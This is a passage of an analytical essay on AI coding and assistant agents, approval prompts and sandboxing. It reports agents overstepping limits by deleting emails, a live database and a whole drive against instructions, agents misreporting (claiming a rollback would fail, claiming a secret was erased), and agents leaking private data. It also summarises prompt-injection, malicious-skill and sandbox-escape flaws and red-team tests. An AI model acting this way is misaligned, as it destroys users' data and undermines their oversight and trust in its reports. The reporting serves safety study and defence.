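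The same idea suggests one way the projects of 2023 could have influenced the use of later agents. Someone who got used to typing "y" in Auto-GPT might have approved commands just as quickly in a later agent. But Auto-GPT's prompts would have added little to this habit, because almost everyone who uses a computer has clicked through licence agreements and cookie notices. Far fewer people ran Auto-GPT, and most of them already had the habit.

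Developers who use agents at work report the same behaviour. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, asking separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others. Perhaps heavy users both hear more about incidents and approve more, but knowing about the danger evidently did not make people read every prompt. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the 61% is not an estimate for developers in general.

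Habituation can also affect settings, because Claude Code and Hermes suggest permanent permissions based on repeated approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work in software and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue. A user who clicks "yes" 14 times without reading can end up with a rule that removes the prompt, and to the agent's maker this would look like a choice to loosen the setting.

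### How much a default changes a choice

Researchers have measured the effects of defaults mostly outside computing, in choices such as whether to join a pension plan or donate organs. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with a total of 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it.

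The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the researchers applied an arcsine transformation to p, the share of people who chose the option. The usual form of this transformation is 2·arcsin(√p), and d is the difference between the two transformed shares. On this scale, a default that raises uptake from one third to two thirds has an effect of 0.68. Across the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, the default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

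The results varied a great deal. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular setting in a particular program. They also looked for signs that journals had left out studies with weak results. In one check, studies with large effects appeared to be missing instead. Adding estimates for these raised d to 0.80, but the researchers advise caution because the results varied so much.

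Their explanation of why defaults work is more useful for agents than the average effect. People may take a default as advice from whoever set it (endorsement), or see it as something they already have and would give up by changing it (endowment). Keeping it may also take less effort than changing it. Defaults had larger effects in studies where endorsement or endowment played a part.

An Auto-GPT user who took the default as advice would have kept the approval prompts, but the effort of answering them was a reason to turn them off. Someone enrolled in a pension plan can forget about it, whereas someone who keeps approval prompts has to answer them all day. Users should therefore become more likely to turn off default approval prompts as they use an agent. They should tend to keep a default without prompts, because nothing reminds them that another setting exists. The many Claude Code users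 who loosened their settings fit the first prediction. Nobody has tested the second on OpenClaw's users.

Isolation is closer to the pension plan, because keeping Open Interpreter's default of running code on the host took no effort. The research on defaults therefore gives more reason to think that the 2023 projects shaped their users' habits on isolation than on approval. However, the studies measured only whether people kept the default in a given choice. They did not test whether those people kept the same habit when they moved to a product with a different default, as a lasting influence from 2023 would require.

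### A security test of OpenClaw and five variants

Several Chinese companies offer their own versions of OpenClaw as desktop programs or cloud services. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 harmful test cases against OpenClaw and five of these versions. They sorted the cases into 13 categories by what an attacker would gain, and counted how often each agent complied. The table shows results in some of these categories for OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

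| Outcome for the attacker | OpenClaw | Range across all six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learns about the machine and its network | 55% | 48–83% |
| Obtains passwords or keys | 0% | 0–86% |
| Sends data to an outside destination | 0% | 0–80% |
| Reaches other machines on the network | 8% | 0–67% |
| Damages files or disrupts a service | 20% | 13–33% |
| All 13 categories | 19% | 16–55% |

All six agents were weakest at withholding information about their surroundings. Such requests are hard to refuse because administrators also have good reasons to make them. Turning on approval prompts might not help much, since some agents, including Claude Code in manual mode, read files without asking.

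The success rates for keys and outgoing data vary most, from zero to more than 80%. These categories are so small that one test case changes the rate by about seven percentage points, but that can't account for such a wide gap. The choice of model explains some of it. With Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 instead of GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw disclosed passwords or keys in 29% of the relevant cases and sent data out in 20%.

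The software around the model also matters. Moonshot's own version, KimiClaw, reached other machines in 67% of the relevant cases, compared with 8% for OpenClaw, though both used Kimi K2.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding software, including looser controls while the agent runs. But the two products differ in many ways besides their settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

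The main comparisons are between models and between products, not between default and stricter settings, so they don't show how many of the successful cases an approval prompt or a sandbox would have prevented in OpenClaw. The effect of an approval prompt would also depend on the user, because it prevents nothing if the user approves the harmful command, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

### The missing experiment

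None of these experiments randomly assigned new users of an agent to different defaults and recorded which settings they used later. That would be the most important test of the claim about 2023. Yan came closest, but the participants supervised one simulated day and did not choose their own settings afterward.

Anthropic could have run such a test when it changed Claude Code's default, by starting a random half of new users in auto mode and the other half in manual mode, then comparing their settings after 10, 50 and 500 sessions. Instead it switched whole subscription plans at a time. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, while sessions launched from scripts still started in manual mode.

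Enterprise customers switched later than other subscribers, so Anthropic could compare the two groups during the months in between. But large companies differ from individual subscribers, and their administrators can fix a mode for everyone. The earlier group also stopped paying for the classifier at about the same time. Any of these could explain a difference between the groups.

A randomised test would not have to be large. Suppose 20% of the users who start with prompts later work without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among users who start without prompts, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 users in each group. If the gap were 27 points, the average for yes-or-no choices in the research on defaults, they would need fewer than 50 in each. Running an agent without prompts on participants' own computers would put their files and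 keys at risk, so researchers should give everyone in both groups a disposable machine with no real credentials on it.

To test influence between products, the researchers would then give everyone a second, unfamiliar agent with no default and ask them to choose between approving each action and letting it run. If people who had started without prompts were more likely to let it run, the first agent's default would have changed what they wanted from the second.

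## Security advisories and incident reports

Two security advisories from July 2023 describe how code that Auto-GPT generated could take control of the user's machine, even if the user had never loosened a setting. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw in a program, lists the affected versions and gives a remedy. Each advisory has a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

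### Two holes in Auto-GPT's isolation

The more severe flaw was in a container install. Docker can build a container from a configuration file that lists, among other things, which parts of the host the container may reach. According to *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, the configuration file in Auto-GPT's main folder was available inside the container without write protection, so Python code running there could rewrite it. The next time the user started Auto-GPT, Docker would use the rewritten version, and the code could gain control of the host. The entry rates the flaw 8.1, or "High", and lists every version before 0.4.3 as affected.

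NVD's *CVE-2023-37273 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, notes that the flawed file included in Auto-GPT's download was not the one suggested in the project's official Docker instructions. Users who wrote their own file from those instructions seem to have avoided the flaw. A file that ships with a program works much like a default, because people use it without examining it.

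The other flaw affected the native install. Version 0.4.1 added a command that let the model supply Python code and a name for the file to save it in. Auto-GPT ran this code in a temporary container but first saved the file on the host. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), it did not check the file name. A name that pointed outside the workspace could therefore make Auto-GPT overwrite another Python file. If that file was part of Auto-GPT itself, the new code would run outside the container at the next start. This flaw scored 7.5, also "High", but lower than the first because it was harder to exploit.

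The entry lists affected versions back to 0.1.0, but versions before 0.4.1 could not have had the flaw because the command did not exist yet. The native install of April 2023 was therefore unaffected.

The developers fixed both flaws in version 0.4.3. The OSV entry for the second flaw also suggests running Auto-GPT in a virtual machine, similar to the README's advice in April.

In both cases the container confined the code while it ran, but the agent or its code could change a file that the host would later trust. The second flaw also involved a new command that wrote files without applying the workspace check. The workspace restriction holds only if every command that writes a file applies that check.

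An attacker would first have had to get malicious code into the agent, for example through a prompt injection. With the default settings, the user would have seen the command before it ran and might have noticed a strange file name. Users of continuous mode or "y -10" lost most or all of that chance and relied on the isolation, which was flawed. Neither entry mentions an actual attack.

### OpenClaw's sandbox relied on Docker's defaults

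OpenClaw's sandbox had a similar weakness three years later. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Thirty-nine concern the boundary between the sandbox and the host, and of those, two are rated critical and 14 high.

OpenClaw built each sandbox from configuration values that it passed to Docker without checking. These values could share any host folder with the container, connect the container directly to the host's network, or turn off some of Linux's protections. They could also give the container access to Docker's controls, which is enough to escape the container. The developers had assumed that only the owner would write these values, but a malicious plugin, a tampered file, or an agent session with write access to the configuration might also change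 them.

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation was "entirely emergent from Docker's own defaults". Docker isolates containers by default, and OpenClaw had no check to reject settings that overrode this. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Its most important part was a new 208-line module that checks the settings before Docker receives them.

The module blocks a list of dangerous folders rather than allowing only a list of safe ones. The blocked folders named in the analysis are system folders and Docker's controls, so users can apparently still share their home folder with the sandbox. Some have good reasons to do so, but the sandbox then does little to protect the files in that folder.

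Auto-GPT isolated generated Python by default, so its flaws exposed users who had kept the default settings. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and users who leave it off have no isolation. The flaw in OpenClaw therefore exposed the more careful users, who had turned the sandbox on and had reason to think it would work.

Another 77 advisories concern the part of OpenClaw that decides which commands may run. In three that Suwansathit and colleagues examine closely, OpenClaw checked a command's text, but the command did something different when it ran. One involved programs that bundle many smaller tools. If a user permanently approved such a program for one purpose, OpenClaw could later let it run any command. Claude Code's broad rules for Python had a similar effect, but in OpenClaw the user could not see this from the rule.

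One attack avoided approval entirely. A malicious skill, posing as a tool for stock prices, contained instructions that led the agent to tell users to first install a program that was malware. Since the user installed it by hand, OpenClaw had no command to check.

The number of advisories depends heavily on how hard people look for flaws, so OpenClaw's total of 470 does not show that it was less secure than Auto-GPT. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub within weeks, which attracted security researchers, and its first 73 advisories came from a single coordinated audit. It also connects to 15 messaging platforms, each of which needs its own code that can contain flaws.

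### Two runs without approval

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave a modified Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the program, ChaosGPT, used GPT-3.5 and ran in continuous mode. It searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever built, identified a Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1961, and posted tweets meant to win support for its plans.

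The user had knowingly turned on continuous mode. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* describes a video, shared on 5 April, in which the program shows the developers' warning about the mode and the user types "y" to continue. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) also mentions the warning. The mode therefore existed within a week of Auto-GPT's release, four days before the earliest dated README that describes it. Users saw the warning in the program as well as in the documentation.

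Keeping the approval prompt would probably have changed nothing in the case of ChaosGPT, because the user wanted to see what the agent would do. ChaosGPT was harmless because its model was weak and it had nothing dangerous within reach. It may matter more as publicity for continuous mode, since the press coverage introduced the setting to people who had never opened Auto-GPT's documentation. The coverage usually repeated the warning too, and nobody knows how many of those people tried the mode.

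A case from November 2025 closely resembles the Downloads example and did real damage. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), a photographer in Greece, identified as Tassos M, was using Google's coding platform Antigravity to build a program that sorts photos by rating. He ran Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. When the agent tried to clear the project's temporary files, its command targeted the top of his D: drive instead of the project folder, deleting everything on the drive and bypassing the Recycle Bin. He could not recover the files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive.

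With approval prompts on, he could have stopped the command. But he told The Register that he was not a developer and knew only a little code, so he might well have approved it. A sandbox containing only the project folder would have protected the rest of the drive whether or not he understood the command.

Tassos took part of the blame for trusting the tool and put the rest on whoever designed it without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. Hermes Agent has a guardrail of this kind, a built-in block on a few catastrophic commands.

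### Requested and enforced approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, told her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting anyway. Willison shared her account, along with a description of her screenshot. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent four messages, the last "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

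TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* reports that Yue lost hundreds of emails. At a trade fair the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). That looks like an exaggeration, because the agent's comments in the screenshot mention a cut-off date and a list of emails to keep.

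Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary, and the instruction was lost. She called it a "rookie mistake" but was not sure she had found the whole cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed one.

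She had relied on requested approval, in which a sentence in the conversation asks the model to check with the user first. The program runs whatever the model proposes, so there is a pause only if the model decides on one. With enforced approval, the program itself holds the action until the user answers, and the model cannot skip the pause. In a case like Yue's, the difference works out roughly as follows:

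1. The user writes "don't delete anything until I say so". The program adds this to the record that it sends to the model on every turn.
2. The agent opens hundreds of emails, and their text fills the record.
3. The program replaces the older part of the record with a summary, such as "The user wants help clearing out the inbox". The condition has disappeared.
4. The model proposes deleting the oldest emails, which is a sensible next step given what the record now contains.
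5. If approval was only requested, the program deletes the emails. If approval is enforced, the program checks a setting stored outside the record, finds that deletions need an answer, and waits.

Compaction can remove a sentence from the record, but it does not change the setting. Similarly, closing the program ends an agent's run, whereas a "stop" message gives the model more text to interpret.

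OpenClaw offered enforced approval prompts, but Yue's agent was evidently able to delete emails without one. The default of running commands without approval cannot explain this, because OpenClaw's developers introduced it in April, more than a month later. She may have turned the prompts off or permanently approved the mail program, but the published accounts do not include her settings.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had a similar experience with Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. But the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but nothing in the software seems to have enforced it,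 since the agent could still run the commands.

The agent's access was also a problem. It was working on a development version of the software but could reach the live version's database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation of the two databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Both measures use software to enforce limits that had depended on the model following instructions.

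Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had reported that restoring an earlier state of the database would not work. A model's reports about damage may be as unreliable as its statements that it will ask for permission before acting.

In 2023, Auto-GPT enforced its approval step in code, so no summary of the conversation could have removed it. In this respect, the step protected cautious users better than instructions protected Yue or Lemkin.

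### A collection of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US vulnerability database (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor, another coding agent, for 37. Ten other programs account for the remaining 95.

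Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it had any effect. Calling all 290 "incidents" would therefore nearly double the number of cases with known harm. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

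The agent overwrote or altered files in 44% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. Of the cases where the outcome is known, 40% involved a loss the user could not fully reverse. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on without any sign that something was wrong.

The researchers also sorted all 290 reports by cause. A report can have several causes, so the numbers add up to more than 290.

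| Source of the problem | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Took an action that did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| Model | Did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| Model | Followed a prompt injection | 21 |
| Agent software | A rule, command filter or sandbox failed to prevent the harm | 147 |
| Agent software | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
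| User | Had let the agent run without prompts | 80 |
| User | Saw a prompt that did not reveal what the command would do | 31 |

In 28 reports, as in Yue's accident, an instruction dropped out of the record after compaction. In 38, the model ignored an instruction, in some cases even after acknowledging it. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still wouldn't receive those the program had removed.

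In 77 of the software failure reports, a shell command bypassed a rule that covered only the agent's built-in file tools, a weakness that workspace restrictions generally have. Another 52 involve filters that check for dangerous commands but miss other commands with the same effect. Hermes Agent's list of dangerous commands has the same gap.

Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and others left the files inside them open to damage. Of six major coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, only Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default. Both offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, and users who see this offer often enough may switch the sandbox off for good. Users can therefore abandon a strict default without ever deciding that the agent deserves more freedom. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deletions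 so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Why reports cannot give a rate

Users had let the agent run without permission prompts in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. The similar percentages are weak evidence that removing the prompts adds almost no risk, because the reports cover 13 programs, include flaws that harmed nobody, and may not mention which mode the user was in.

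More basically, the reports don't show how many times people used an agent in each mode, a problem much like the one with Anthropic's flagged sessions. Without that number, nobody can calculate a rate for each mode and tell which is safer. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code do not show that it is more dangerous than Cursor. Claude Code may have more users, or users who are more inclined to file issues on GitHub.

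Even if the number of runs were known, the count of reports would be misleading, because dramatic failures get more attention. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed, and her job was a large part of the story. Tassos posted on Reddit, where the press found him. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) lists two press articles about his case, and its editors added the entry four months after the event. People who quickly restore a deleted folder from a backup seldom tell anyone. People also don't report the dangerous commands they refused, so these collections don't show when approval prompts worked.

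Some serious harm goes unreported too. A user whose keys leak may never find out. In 8% of Zhong and colleagues' cases where it is known whether the user noticed the harm, the user had not, and security researchers reported it. Leaks may therefore be more common, relative to deletions, than the collection suggests.

The collection also starts almost a year after Auto-GPT's release. It cannot show whether agents caused more harm in 2025 than in 2023, or whether the settings of 2023 contributed to any increase.

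### Undoing changes instead of approving them

Zhong and colleagues propose a way to protect files that does not depend on anyone reading commands in advance. They built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and finds files) that sits between the agent and the user's real files. In the Downloads example, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent runs its faulty script without an approval prompt.
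2. The script tries to open files elsewhere in the home folder. By default, YoloFS asks the user before it allows this. The question names the file or folder, so the user does not have to understand any Python to notice that it lies outside Downloads.
3. If the user allows the access anyway, the script's deletions take effect only in a temporary layer. The original files stay where they are.
4. After the command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If the list shows a mistake, the agent can return to the state before the command and try again.
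5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself.

In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed in a temporary layer where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less with it.

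The designers ran these tests themselves, on only 11 tasks. The last step also depends on the user, who might be tired and commit a long list of changes as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved commands. But the user reviews the changes together at the end, from a list that shows what actually happened to the files.

Undoing a change does not help with a leaked key, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's machine and would not have saved Yue's emails, which were on a mail server.

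### Two weeks of deliberate attacks

Researchers can also look for failures on purpose. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up OpenClaw agents with email accounts, file storage, a shell and access to the chat service Discord. In February 2026, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them. The study documents 11 cases.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, but in other ways the setup was looser than OpenClaw's defaults at the time. The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Many people could talk to each agent, although OpenClaw's developers advise against giving untrusted people access. The results are therefore not a test of OpenClaw as most people would have installed it that month. But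 by early April, OpenClaw's default also let the agent run any shell command on the user's own computer without approval.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. After the researcher confirmed twice, the agent wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. The agent had sought approval for a destructive step from the person making the request instead of from its owner. An approval prompt enforced by the program would have prevented this only if the program had sent it to the owner.

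Other cases involved private information. One researcher got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine, after claiming to be in a hurry. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but sent the email containing it when asked for the emails themselves. An approval prompt for shell commands might not have helped, since reading and summarising email is what owners want such an assistant to do. Limiting which emails the agents could reach would have been more effective.

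Some cases raised the same concerns about cost as in 2023. Two agents instructed to reply to each other kept going for about an hour. In another attempt, an agent given a simple request to monitor a file started two background scripts that would never end, then reported that the setup was complete.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and their participants were experts who were looking for failures.

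The researchers were surprised by how little the agents did on their own. OpenClaw lets an agent schedule tasks for itself and check in every 30 minutes, but the agents rarely used these features unless their owners directed them to. Even an agent instructed to act autonomously tended to ask for detailed guidance. Loose settings let the agents work unsupervised, but people initiated most of their activity during these two weeks.

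## Three explanations of permissive practice today

People explain today's permissive practice in three ways, which give the projects of 2023 very different roles. The normalization explanation is that early agents such as Auto-GPT made it ordinary to run a model unsupervised, and each run that did no visible harm made people a little less cautious. The convenience explanation is that having to approve every action defeats the purpose of an agent, so every capable agent acquires a bypass mode, whatever came before it. If convenience accounts for most of today's practice, that practice would be much the same without Auto-GPT. The learning explanation is that developers saw agents fail and responded with sandboxes and better checks, which accounts for the ways practice has become less permissive.

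### How NASA came to accept a faulty seal

The idea of normalization comes from the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F.

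Vaughan began with the idea that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she had spent about half a year on the inquiry's records before she realised her mistake. What she had taken for violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". In her account, the decision came out of a process that went roughly like this:

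1. Engineers find damage to the O-rings after a flight. They can't observe the seals in the air, so they learn about them only when the boosters come back.
2. They look for the cause and make a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty.
3. The shuttle flies again and returns. The team takes this as evidence that the repair works and that the remaining damage is tolerable.
4. After several rounds, NASA treats the problem as an "acceptable risk", and new damage is no longer a reason to stop flying.
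5. When engineers object to a launch in cold weather, they have to show that it is unsafe, and they don't have enough data to do so.

Normalization of deviance does not require anyone to be reckless. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast it with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly trade safety for some other benefit. They draw four mechanisms from the research on such failures: production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, a record of success gives false assurance, the division of labour keeps information from the people who could act on it, and outside overseers grow too close to those they oversee.

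The first two apply easily to a person at a laptop, who wants the work finished and remembers that nothing went wrong yesterday. Information can be lost there too. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that he or she couldn't really perceive what an agent's sub-agents (helpers the agent starts for parts of a task) were doing. But a hobbyist who tried Auto-GPT in 2023 had no launch schedule or regulator, and usually no colleagues who had to agree that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan's theory is about groups, so it fits a company that lets all its developers use bypass mode better than it fits that hobbyist.

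### From the shuttle to AI agents

Security specialists were using Vaughan's idea well before AI agents existed. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) drew it from a discussion of a plane crash whose pilots had repeatedly ignored checklists and warning signs. If people who work with computers were already prone to normalizing deviance in 2016, some of the tolerance for permissive agents in 2023 predated the agents.

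The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison recommended the essay that December because it addressed his long-standing worry that nobody would care about prompt injection until an attack caused real economic harm. Willison says Vaughan described organisations that ignore safety protocols, get away with it, and build that attitude into their culture.

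That summary is looser than Vaughan's finding. She found that NASA's staff followed their rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. The difference matters for agents because someone who types a flag containing the word "dangerously" has been warned that it is unsafe. On the forum Hacker News, where he posts as simonw, Willison wrote that he sometimes runs both Claude Code and Codex in bypass mode despite the risk, crossing his fingers. He is knowingly gambling, which is closer to the calculating model that Vaughan rejected. But in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he also describes something nearer to her account. Each time he runs an agent this way, he says, his computer doesn't get wiped, and he thinks "oh, it's fine".

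Harmless runs are some evidence that an agent is safe, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If every run carries the same independent chance of harm, a user who has had *n* harmless runs can be 95% confident that the chance is below about 3/*n*. After 300 harmless runs the limit is about 1%, because a 1% risk would leave only a 5% chance of getting through all 300 unharmed (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is some reassurance about accidents, though a 1% chance per run of losing a disk would still be very bad for someone who starts five runs a day. It is much less reassuring about attacks, because the risk changes as soon as somebody plants a malicious instruction in a popular software package, and the earlier runs don't measure the new risk.

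Every six months, Willison has predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and he admits that none has happened. For 2026 he forecast "a challenger disaster for coding agents security". In August of that year, Willison (2026) wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by December. His missed forecasts could mean that people have been lucky and are growing careless, or that he overestimated the danger. Normalization theory is hard to use here because under it we would expect quiet years before a disaster, but we would also see quiet years if no disaster were coming. Barkett and colleagues concede this about their own argument, which concerns the leading AI companies and not open-source agents. They write that the full evidence appears only after the failure and that "consistency is not proof" until then.

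### The cost of staying at the keyboard

People who prefer the convenience explanation start from the burden of approval prompts. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts, Willison (2025) said that Claude Code in bypass mode "genuinely feels like a completely different product". The default mode at the time needed his constant attention, while bypass mode let him give the agent a problem and go and do something else.

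One of his examples was getting a newly released text-recognition model to run on an unusual computer, a fiddly job that he did not much want to do himself. He started a fresh Docker container, told Claude Code to work it out, and had breakfast. The job took 40 minutes and three further messages from him. He finished two other projects in the same 48 hours, and all three were "side quests" that he would otherwise not have had time for. He would not have sat through them if he had had to approve each action.

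Salerno and colleagues heard the same complaint in interviews. One developer said that having to click something every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Anthropic conceded this when it introduced auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls the old default safe but says that it stops users from starting a large task and walking away.

Approval prompts also take up a larger share of the user's time as agents improve. Suppose an agent works for a minute between prompts and the user needs 15 seconds to read each one. A single session then takes up a fifth of the user's time, and five sessions take up all of it. If a faster agent asks after every 10 seconds of work, one session takes up 60%. Vorwerck likewise argues that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

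Convenience can explain missing sandboxes as well as missing approval prompts, since Anthropic itself calls sandboxing high-maintenance. But if developers do the setup, the safe choice can also be the easiest one for users. According to the blog post *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox and limits network access by default, and asks for approval when an action would cross those limits.

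### Developers who respond to failures

The learning explanation has fewer outspoken advocates, but developers often describe their own changes in these terms. Anthropic keeps an internal log of occasions when its agents misbehaved, and it used such cases to decide what auto mode should block. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. In an example adapted from the log, an agent gets a login error and, without asking, searches configuration files for other keys it could use. Auto mode blocks this because the keys may belong to a different task.

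Claude Code's optional sandbox, added in October 2025, is another example of a better check. On a Mac, Willison explained, a component of Apple's operating system runs each command under a written policy that lists which files the command may touch. The policy lets the command connect only to a proxy, a go-between program that decides which websites it may reach. Claude Code still asks the user in the less common case where a command tries a new site, and the user can allow the connection once, always or not at all. Codex uses the same Apple component, although Apple has officially discouraged its use since at least 2017.

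Users can learn from failures too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees became more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all similar.

### What the record supports

If the normalization explanation is right about 2023, later agents should have borrowed settings from the early projects, warnings should have faded, and people who used the early tools should be more tolerant of permissive settings than people who did not.

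There is only weak evidence that later agents borrowed their approval settings from Auto-GPT or Open Interpreter. No known documentation traces the settings to either project, and in the one reported case of shared code, the code passed from a later agent to an earlier one.

Auto-GPT's developers made their warnings slightly more emphatic, Anthropic put one into the name of the flag "--dangerously-skip-permissions", and Hermes Agent shows a red banner. OpenClaw, however, adopted as its default what Auto-GPT's developers had advised against. Warnings have also weakened in conversation. Willison told his audience that the name of Anthropic's flag was a mouthful and that he would use its "better name", YOLO mode, which jokingly hints at recklessness by borrowing the slang for "you only live once".

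Nobody has tested the prediction about exposure, though a rough test may be possible. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Of the full sample of 115, 19.1% had used AI assistants for more than two years, but the researchers do not report whether those 22 people were the less careful ones. Even if they were, the result would be hard to interpret, because long experience also brings fatigue and sometimes well-founded trust. One interviewee had grown more trusting because the tools had matured. A better survey would ask about Auto-GPT and Open Interpreter, then compare their former users with equally experienced people who started later.

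There is fair evidence that people grow used to the agent they are using now, but very little that the habit came from the agents of 2023.

The convenience explanation does better on its main prediction. Bypass settings exist in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Google's Antigravity, which come from different organisations and present the setting in different ways. Cline, another coding agent, lets users choose which categories of action to approve automatically. But normalization predicts this too. Auto-GPT was so famous that it is hard to find a later developer who certainly hadn't heard of it, and today's developers also watch each other. Older software provides a better test. Command-line programs let users skip confirmation long before 2023, for example with the "-y" option of apt-get, a program that installs software on Linux, so programmers did not need Auto-GPT to give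 them the idea.

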